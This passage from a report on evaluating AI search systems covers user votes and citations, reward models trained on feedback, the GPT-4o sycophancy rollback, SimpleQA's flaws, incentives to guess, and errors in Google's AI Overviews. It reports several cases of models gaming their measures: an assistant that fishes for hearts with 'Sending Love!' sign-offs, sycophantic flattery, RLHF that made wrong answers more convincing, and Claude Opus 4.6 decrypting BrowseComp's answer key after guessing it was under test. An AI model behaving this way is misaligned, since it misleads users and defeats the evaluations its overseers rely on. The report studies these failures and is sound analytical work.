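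| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

The last three rows are based on much less data than the others. To classify the citations, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations, about 100 for each of eight types of question, and collected the cited pages for 780. A language model then matched each claim in an answer with the pages it cited and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

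Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That conclusion is a little too strong for a sample of that size. If each conversation supplied one vote, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.07 at best, so the 0.02 difference between the supporting and irrelevant coefficients has a margin of error of at least 0.2. A moderate preference for supporting citations could therefore go undetected. The lack of a measured effect for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret, because such citations are probably rare. But the positive coefficient for irrelevant citations is too large to dismiss as chance. It corresponds to a probability of winning plausibly between about 53 and 60 percent.

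Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely correlational", and the result has other possible explanations. Answers with more irrelevant links probably also make more claims, and users may prefer them for the claims. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention holding length fixed when they separated supporting from irrelevant citations. In Arena's earlier analysis of 7,000 votes, length and the number of citations were both still associated with votes when the model included all the measured features. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole preference for links, although that analysis did not measure the quality of the links.

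An experiment could test whether irrelevant links affect votes by adding them to an answer for a random half of the users who see it. Arena randomised only the format of the citations, showing some in each company's own style and others in a standard one. The standard style had a coefficient of 0.044, enough to raise an even chance of winning a vote to about 51 percent. The style of the links therefore had little effect on votes, but Arena's test did not measure the effect of their number or relevance.

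No model provider had early access to the votes during the collection period, and Miroyan and colleagues put no unreleased models on the site. No company could have tuned its model to these votes, so the result is evidence of a gap between votes and support, but not of gaming.

### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Scientists judging scientific answers seem to have the opposite preference. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of votes on answers to research questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training.

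Hou and colleagues counted the citations in each answer and also measured their diversity by the Shannon index:

*D* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of them twice doubles the count to eight but leaves the diversity at 2, while citing a single paper four times gives a diversity of 0.

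In SciArena, one standard deviation more diversity was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of an answer winning, and one standard deviation more citations with a 3.5 point lower chance. The differences in ResearchQA were larger and in the same directions, 11.7 points higher for diversity and 6.5 points lower for citation count, but had wide margins of error. These results are also correlational.

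The disagreement with Search Arena may arise partly because only the SciArena analysis held source diversity fixed. If an answer's citations increase while its source diversity stays the same, the extra citations mostly repeat sources already cited. The Search Arena regressions had no measure of diversity, so a preference for diverse sources would have shown up as a preference for more citations. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because even if each extra standard deviation of citations in SciArena brought a full standard deviation of diversity, the 1.8-point gain from diversity would not offset the 3.5-point loss from citations.

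The two models in each scientific comparison also wrote from the same retrieved papers, whereas each model in Search Arena did its own search. An answer with more links in Search Arena may therefore come from a model that found more material. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 64 percent of its votes when it retrieved a lot of text and 58 percent when it retrieved less.

Expertise probably matters too. A researcher who knows the literature can tell that a fourth citation of the same survey adds nothing. The researchers could read the cited sources, though it isn't clear how often they did. Ordinary users can open links too, but King, Miroyan and Wu, writing for Arena, say that references make an answer feel grounded even if nobody clicks on them.

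Votes also depend on the kind of question, even among the same voters. In Search Arena, the number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help fixing a program. Asking researchers and ordinary users to vote on the same pairs of answers would help separate the effect of the voter from that of the question.

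In ResearchQA, the researchers did penalise one kind of bad citation. An answer lost about 10 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. But a reader can see such a mismatch without opening the papers. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results don't show whether experts would reject the kind of irrelevant citation that Search Arena's users seem to accept.

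### The case for letting users decide

Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. They defend votes on the grounds that only the person who typed a question knows the intention behind it, while a hired expert has to guess. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would give 50 percent. Some of the remaining disagreements may be the experts' mistakes.

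King and colleagues add that many questions have no single right answer. Only 19 percent of the prompts in Search Arena were requests for a fact, and the rest were requests for things like recommendations, explanations and comparisons. If somebody asks for advice on buying a laptop for under $1,500, her own opinion of the answer is about as good a measure of its quality as a company can get on the same day.

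Some evidence also suggests that voters respond to what an answer contains. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's general chat section with and without web search, and hid the citations so that links couldn't influence voters. Over 544 votes, neither version did significantly better, but on factual questions users preferred the version that had searched. They may have recognised better information or liked the more precise dates and figures, which are persuasive even when wrong.

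This defence works much better for usefulness than for correctness. The woman who asks about the Sunday ferry knows whether she wanted the times as well as a yes or no, but she doesn't know whether the ferry runs. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Unlike bad grammar, a factual error is visible only to readers who already know the fact.

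### Adjusting the score for style

One remedy is to keep the votes but adjust the ranking for style. LMSYS did this for Chatbot Arena by adding answer length and formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley-Terry model, as Miroyan and colleagues later did with citations. The resulting strengths estimate how the language models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose one engine wins 60 percent of its votes against another, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Winning 60 percent of votes corresponds to a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If length accounts for 0.33 of that lead, as in Search Arena, about 0.07 remains, and the engine would win only about 52 percent of votes if the answers were equally long.

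The correction substantially changed the rankings in 2024. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each formatting feature. In Search Arena, adjusting for length, citations and types of source moved the models' scores closer together.

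Other versions of this method adjust for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emotional tone and the number of emojis. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate voting platform that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

A longer answer may be better because it has room for more detail, so a regression that removes the effect of length also removes some of the credit for that detail. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation. Adjusting for the number of citations has the same problem, because it discounts a link to the operator's timetable as much as a link to a page of car fares. A model can also still gain from any quality the regression doesn't adjust for, such as a confident tone.

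*Style Over Substance* suggests asking evaluators to score several qualities separately, with a ranking for each. This improved grading by language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve grading by crowd workers. The workers may not have known the facts, in which case scoring accuracy separately would not help.

Adjusting a ranking also doesn't change the votes, so a company that trains on them will still train on the voters' biases. Even a few biased examples may cause trouble. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of how preference data can favour lists, bold text and similar formatting, found that less than 1 percent biased data was enough to inject a significant bias.

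### Training a model to win approval

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early search assistant trained on human preferences, was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote the pages it found. People compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices. The best version generated several answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-*n* selection). People preferred these answers to ones written by human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

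Wen and colleagues tested a similar concern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

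Meta has since tried training on a reaction from real users, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its chat assistant (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, often in personal conversations or to end a chat on a friendly note. But users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to come back in the second week, so hearts looked like a reasonable sign of satisfaction.

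Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts from users. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained to get hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts each version received. They then trained three assistants using this reward model and others that scored helpfulness and safety. The three differed only in the weight on the hearts reward, and each was shown to randomly chosen users.

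| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | Lower still |

Safety scores also fell. The assistant's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and putting too much weight on hearts led it to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, because a friendly goodbye attracts hearts without making the reply better.

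This is better evidence than a correlation between votes and style. Only the weight on hearts differed between the assistants, so the changes are very likely effects of optimising for hearts. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the assistant gained up to 28 percent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results for the aggressive version don't fit that claim. The results for the moderate version fit it better. Helpfulness was also measured only by a proxy, the score of a model trained on hired annotators' judgements, and nobody checked whether the replies became less accurate.

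The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses their request. The closest equivalent in search is an honest answer such as "I can't find a current timetable". If users dislike those answers too, training on their reactions would encourage an engine to guess.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

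The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

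Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of questions, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no number to support this, because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the update.

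OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the measures it uses in A/B tests. The test meant to catch problems therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would be expected to do well on it. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, who were closer to an independent check.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

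The update looks like specification gaming because it did well on the measures OpenAI used but, by the company's own judgement, failed their purpose. OpenAI clearly released it because of those measures. It is less certain what role user votes played in training. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, several things changed at once, and it has not published a comparison with a version trained without the additional reward. Meta's experiment makes the explanation more plausible because it changed only the weight on user reactions and also produced a model that was more eager to please.

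People ask ChatGPT for facts, though it is not mainly a search engine, and a search engine could fail in the same way. If a user asks, "The ferry doesn't run on Sundays, does it?", an engine trained to please users may agree even if the ferry does run.

### A search assistant trained behind a gate

The Chinese social platform RedNote has tried to keep user appeal from outweighing accuracy in its AI search. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored the model's answers with fixed rules and automated graders instead of training it on raw votes. They adjusted the graders to match the judgements of human experts.

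One group of experts saw only the question and the answer, as a user would, while the other also saw the grader's reasoning and the evidence behind the answer. If the groups disagreed, for example because an answer read well but contained a subtle error, senior experts decided the case. This setup lets the company compare how good an answer seems with how good it is on inspection.

Wu and colleagues divide the scores into two sets. The first covers minimum requirements, such as factual grounding and basic logic. The second covers what makes an answer pleasant and useful, such as putting the main point first. Simply adding all the scores together, they argue, would let the model gain on the easy ones at the expense of facts. They multiply the two sets instead:

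*R* = *B* × *U*

*U* is a weighted average of the scores for usefulness. *B*, the gate, is a geometric mean of the scores for the minimum requirements, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, with a small constant δ that keeps the training stable:

*B* = [(*s*₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (*s*ₘ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/*m*)

Suppose there are three minimum requirements and δ is 0.01. An answer that scores 0 for grounding and 1 for the other two has a *B* of 0.21, so it loses nearly four fifths of its reward. If it scores 0.5 for grounding instead, *B* is 0.80 and it loses only a fifth. With a usefulness of 0.8, its total reward is then 0.64, which is more than a fully grounded answer with a usefulness of 0.6 gets. The gate therefore reduces the reward heavily for a complete failure but fairly lightly for a partial one. The light penalty for partial failures matters less if most scores are close to 0 or 1, as Wu and colleagues intend.

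In an A/B test against RedNote's previous system, the gated model raised the "valid consumption rate", a measure of engagement with the answers, by 1.03 percent and reduced the rate at which people searched again by 2.81 percent. These are good signs that users liked it at least as well as the old system, but measures of behaviour can't show whether its answers were more often correct.

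## Factual benchmarks and average accuracy

A company can test correctness more directly by asking its system questions with known answers than by watching users. A fixed set of such questions is called a benchmark, and the usual score is the share the system answers correctly. Whether a high score justifies the common conclusion that a search product is reliable depends on which questions the benchmark includes, how much of each answer the grader checks, whether the answer key is correct, and whether the system could have found the key online.

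### How SimpleQA works

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how hired trainers wrote them. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and a link to a page supporting it. The trainer also looked at four answers from OpenAI's models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

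A language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two.

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models," which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. It also combines the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o answered 38 percent of the questions correctly without searching the web, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 43 percent.

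### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions seem to have found some easy ways to produce hard ones. The benchmark has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) suspect in *SimpleQA Verified* that poorly chosen incentives led the trainers to repeat themselves. If so, the repetition is a small case of specification gaming inside the benchmark, since a trainer can meet every written rule by asking the same question about one town after another.

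Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Drop questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources | 1,073 |
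| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 |

The revised benchmark also changed how numbers are graded. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 got no credit, because the reference answer was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding these ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, and dropping the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6. The model itself didn't change, so a difference of two or three points between scores from different versions of a benchmark means very little.

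### Scores with web search

These scores are for models working from memory, and search raises them substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 55 percent on the original SimpleQA without search, and about 91 percent with search on the 500 questions that the Search Arena researchers used. Google's AI Overviews also scored about 91 percent in Oumi's audit in early 2026. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when a model can use tools, and recommend using the benchmark only to test what a model remembers.

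For a search product, SimpleQA mostly tests whether the system can find a page and copy a fact from it. That is often easy, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is a harder test, with 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to check. A question may describe a person or a paper through several obscure clues, so the system has to search many pages. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o with browsing answered about 2 percent of the questions correctly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement in persistent searching, but a model that may spend many minutes on one question is a different product from an overview that has to appear almost immediately.

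### Whether the questions are like users' questions

Only 19.3 percent of the prompts in Search Arena asked for a fact. A product that got 91 percent of those right would have an overall accuracy of 58 percent if it got half of the other prompts right, and 94 percent if it got 95 percent of them right. SimpleQA can't distinguish these two products because it tests only factual questions. Search Arena's users may not be typical, but people certainly ask Google other kinds of questions too.

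SimpleQA's rules also exclude many ordinary lookups, because a question's answer must not change over time. The question about the Sunday ferry to Carrick Holm would not qualify, since the operator may change the timetable. Questions about prices, opening hours and the weather are excluded for the same reason, and these are the questions for which an out-of-date page does the most damage.

Starting from real searches only partly makes a benchmark representative. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions that reflect what many users want to know, filtered to remove those that models found easy and those whose answers Wikipedia didn't support. Each topic may interest many people, but the difficulty no longer represents what they ask. Removing easy questions helps compare strong models, since a test that every model passes can't rank them, but it makes the score a poor estimate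 of how often a user gets a wrong answer.

Critics of search companies rely on the same assumption when they turn a benchmark score into a count of errors. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) uses the 91 percent accuracy in Oumi's audit to conclude that Google gives millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour. If one in five produced an overview, a 9 percent error rate would mean about 10 million wrong answers an hour. But if ordinary questions are much easier and the error rate is only 1 percent, the count would be about 1 million. Both numbers are large, but SimpleQA gives no way to choose between them.

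### What the grade covers

SimpleQA's grader checks the requested fact, and in SimpleQA Verified it is instructed to ignore any additional information that doesn't contradict the reference answer. One question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950. The answer counts as correct even though, if the question's dates are right, the model's end date is a year late.

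This rule suits a test of whether a model knows one fact, but a user reads the whole answer. If an overview correctly says that the ferry runs on Sundays but gives the wrong departure time, it would pass on the first point, and the user could still miss the ferry. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that do well on short answers also write accurate long ones.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC graded whole answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. It is tempting to set this beside the 9 percent of SimpleQA questions that AI Overviews got wrong and conclude that AI is five times worse at news. The two figures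 count different things:

| | SimpleQA | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One fact that doesn't change | The news, which does |
| What the grader judges | The requested fact | The whole answer |
| What counts against the system | A wrong or missing fact | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context, or the separation of fact and opinion |
| Grader | A language model with an answer key | A journalist |

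An entirely true answer can still count among the 45 percent with significant issues if it credits a claim to the wrong broadcaster. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31 percent of answers. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sources. Major accuracy problems, the closest equivalent to a benchmark's error rate, appeared in 20 percent of answers.

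That 20 percent is a share of whole answers, and longer answers have more chances to fail, as they do with citation support. If errors were independent, a system that got 98 percent of its statements right would make at least one error in about 18 percent of ten-statement answers.

The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism, and deciding whether an answer has enough context takes more judgment than checking a date. But the study examined the answers readers receive, so a high SimpleQA score does not rebut its findings.

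### Whether the answer key is right

OpenAI checked the answer key by giving 1,000 questions to a third trainer. Wei and colleagues read the disagreements by hand and traced 28 of them to faults in the data, so they estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. Some of the faulty questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

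A 3 percent error rate in a benchmark's answer key hardly matters when models score 40 percent, but it matters a lot when they score 91 percent. If a system scoring 91 percent gives the true answer to every question with a wrong key, then three of the nine answers marked wrong per hundred questions are actually correct. Above about 97 percent, a higher score may mean that the system has learned to reproduce the errors in the key.

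Haas and colleagues found a higher rate of problem questions than Wei and colleagues did. Of the 1,218 questions left after balancing, they dropped 145, or 12 percent, because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Their test was broader, though, and conflicting sources don't always mean that the answer key is wrong.

Their method may also have raised the share of bad questions. At several steps they preferred questions that three leading models had all failed. A correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for errors in the key, which is another case of regressional Goodhart, with difficulty as the measure. Suppose 3 percent of questions have wrong keys, and all three models fail every one of these and the same 40 percent of the sound questions. About 7 percent of the questions that all three fail would then have wrong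 keys.

### Answers that the system can look up

OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers, and Google published those of SimpleQA Verified, so a system with a search tool can find them on the web. For example, the paper by Wei and colleagues names the winner of the Frank Rosenblatt Award, which is the answer to one of the questions. A system that finds the name there gets full credit without doing the research the question was meant to test.

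For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), researchers at Scale AI examined the logs of search agents taking SimpleQA and two other benchmarks. On about 3 percent of the questions, the agents came across copies of the dataset, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent, though copies remained elsewhere. Most of a high score therefore probably doesn't come from copied answers, but 3 percent of the questions is enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

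BrowseComp's makers encrypted the answers to prevent this. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had got around the encryption on two of the questions. After long, unsuccessful searches, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and wrote code to decrypt them. This meets the literal objective of answering correctly but defeats the purpose of the test. It is unknown whether training on similar tasks produced the behaviour. Two questions out of 1,266 barely affect the score, but the problem is likely to grow because more capable searchers are also better at finding the answer key.

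### When guessing pays

Suppose a search engine finds two conflicting timetables and is 60 percent confident that the Sunday ferry runs. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, answering yes earns 0.6 points on average. Guessing would still score better than "I don't know" at 5 percent confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

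Search reduces the number of questions for which the system lacks a reliable answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search fails, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's confidence is *c*, the expected score from answering is

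*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.) The engine that is 60 percent confident about the ferry now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say that it isn't sure. At 90 percent confidence it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer.

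The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. In the table below, the first three columns show SimpleQA Verified results for models without search in 2025, and the last two apply penalties to those results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
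| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 has far lower accuracy than the other two models, but when it did answer, it was right 54 percent of the time, about as often as they were. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores well above them, though a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat all three. This comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned one. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering.

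SimpleQA's F-score weakens the incentive without removing it. Wei and colleagues warn that it rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50 percent sure. Their formula implies an even lower bar. If *C* answers are correct, *W* are wrong and *N* questions go unanswered, then

*F* = 2*C* / (2*C* + 2*W* + *N*)

Answering one more question, with a probability *c* of being right, adds 2*c* on average to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises the expected score whenever *c* is greater than *F*/2, where *F* is the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 56 percent can therefore raise its expected score with any guess that has more than a 28 percent chance of being right.

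Few benchmarks penalize wrong answers more than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine score answers as right or wrong, and the tenth may give some credit for admitting uncertainty. AA-Omniscience (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, so a model raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Search companies publish too little about their internal scoring to tell whether any of them uses such a rule to choose which version to release.

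Google's product does sometimes decline to answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found 157 overviews in the code of results pages that Google had generated but hidden from the user, about 11 percent of all those it generated. About 16 percent of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the query, compared with 1 percent of the visible ones. An accuracy score that counts a missing answer as a failure would penalise Google for hiding them.

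### Errors that differ in harm

Average accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose one engine makes five mistakes in a hundred answers, all about the year a museum opened. Another makes three mistakes in a hundred. Two are about museums, and in the third it tells a pregnant woman that a risky food is safe. The second engine is more accurate, at 97 percent to the first's 95, but most people would rather have the first. If a museum mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and the food mistake as 100, the harm totals 5 for the first engine and 102 for the second.

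The same reasoning gives a threshold for answering. If a wrong answer does *h* times as much harm as a right one does good, the engine should answer only when its confidence is above *h*/(1 + *h*). For a question about a museum, *h* may be 1, which makes the threshold 50 percent. If *h* is 99, the threshold is 99 percent. The threshold can also depend on which answer the engine gives. It should be higher for telling a pregnant user that a cheese is safe than for telling her it is unsafe, because she could lose the pregnancy if the cheese is wrongly called safe, but would only miss a food she could have eaten if it is wrongly called unsafe.

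There is no agreed list of these weights. Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the people using it. A company could still set rough weights for broad categories, such as medicine, money and everything else. This seems better than weighting all errors equally, which is also a judgement about harm, and a fairly implausible one.

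Hu and colleagues studied baby care and pregnancy, where the weights would be high. In April 2025, they submitted 1,508 questions on these topics to Google, and 84 percent produced a visible overview. Two annotators judged nearly 97 percent of these overviews highly relevant. Only 11 percent included advice to consult a medical professional, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice.

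In 322 cases, the page also showed a featured snippet, an older kind of answer that Google extracts from a single web page. The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in about a third of these cases:

| Comparison of the overview with the snippet | Share of the 322 pairs |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 67.7% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or degrees of risk | 11.8% |
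| Direct contradiction | 1.8% |

In about six pairs, the two answers directly contradicted each other. One pair gave conflicting guidance on eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, which can cause miscarriage. Hu and colleagues didn't grade either answer as true or false, so the one-third figure is not the overviews' error rate. The snippet may have been wrong instead, and two reputable sources may give different ages for the same milestone. The audit does show that a relevance score of 97 percent can coexist with contradictory advice on a single page.

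In January 2026, the Guardian asked health charities and medical experts about particular overviews. One had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could leave patients too weak for treatment. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later removed the overviews for some searches about liver blood tests, which the newspaper had also used as an example.

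A handful of chosen cases can't show how often such errors happen. Google's reply about reputable sources doesn't address the complaint, because the experts objected to the advice itself. A company that weighs errors by harm needs an average over thousands of queries to measure how often errors happen, and experts who can recognise the rare mistakes that do the most harm.

### When the harm falls on somebody else

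Some false answers do little harm to the person who searched. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that linked the company to subscription traps and other shady practices. Google's autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed the company's name, according to the Munich regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026).

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the companies to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

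On 28 May, the Munich court granted most of an interim injunction against Google, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. German courts had previously treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they list. The court held that an overview is different because Google's system writes new statements. According to The Decoder, the court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the shady companies. Google had argued that its text drew on other websites, and pointed to customers' complaints about the publishers' subscriptions and service.

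Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because readers could understand the overview on its own and nothing in it indicated that it was unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people generally regarded it as unreliable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

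The publishers' loss would not have appeared in any of Google's usual measures, because they weren't the ones searching and a user who believed the overview may have been grateful for the warning. On a benchmark, the overview would have counted as one error among thousands, if the benchmark had included the query. Legal liability gives Google a reason to weigh such errors more heavily and to require more confidence before it accuses a company of fraud. It may also lead Google to withhold some true warnings, because real fraudsters can send warning letters too.

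## Language models as graders

A benchmark can only include questions whose answers someone has already written down. Results for other questions have to be read and graded, and search companies and researchers now give much of this work to LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of a search system or another model.

### How Bing moved to automated ratings

For many years, Microsoft paid crowd workers to label web pages as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and used the labels to test Bing and train its ranking. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) explains that these workers often misunderstood what the searcher wanted. If someone types a company's name to get to its site, a rater who doesn't realise this will rate the site no higher than other relevant pages, and hiring more raters who make the same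 mistake doesn't help.

Microsoft therefore collected labels from people who had made the searches themselves, mostly its own employees and contractors. They marked results as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs in which one result was rated above the other. The company then tried different prompts for GPT-4 and chose the one whose labels best matched these preferences.

| Who labels | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Speed | Cost |
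|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 times | 1/20 |

By late 2022, Bing used language models alongside expert human raters for most of the measures it computes without live users. When Microsoft retrained parts of its ranking on the new labels, relevance improved as much in one step as it normally did in six months. Trained assessors still re-label a sample every week.

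The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. In a separate test on an older research collection, Thomas and colleagues measured agreement with expert assessors by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

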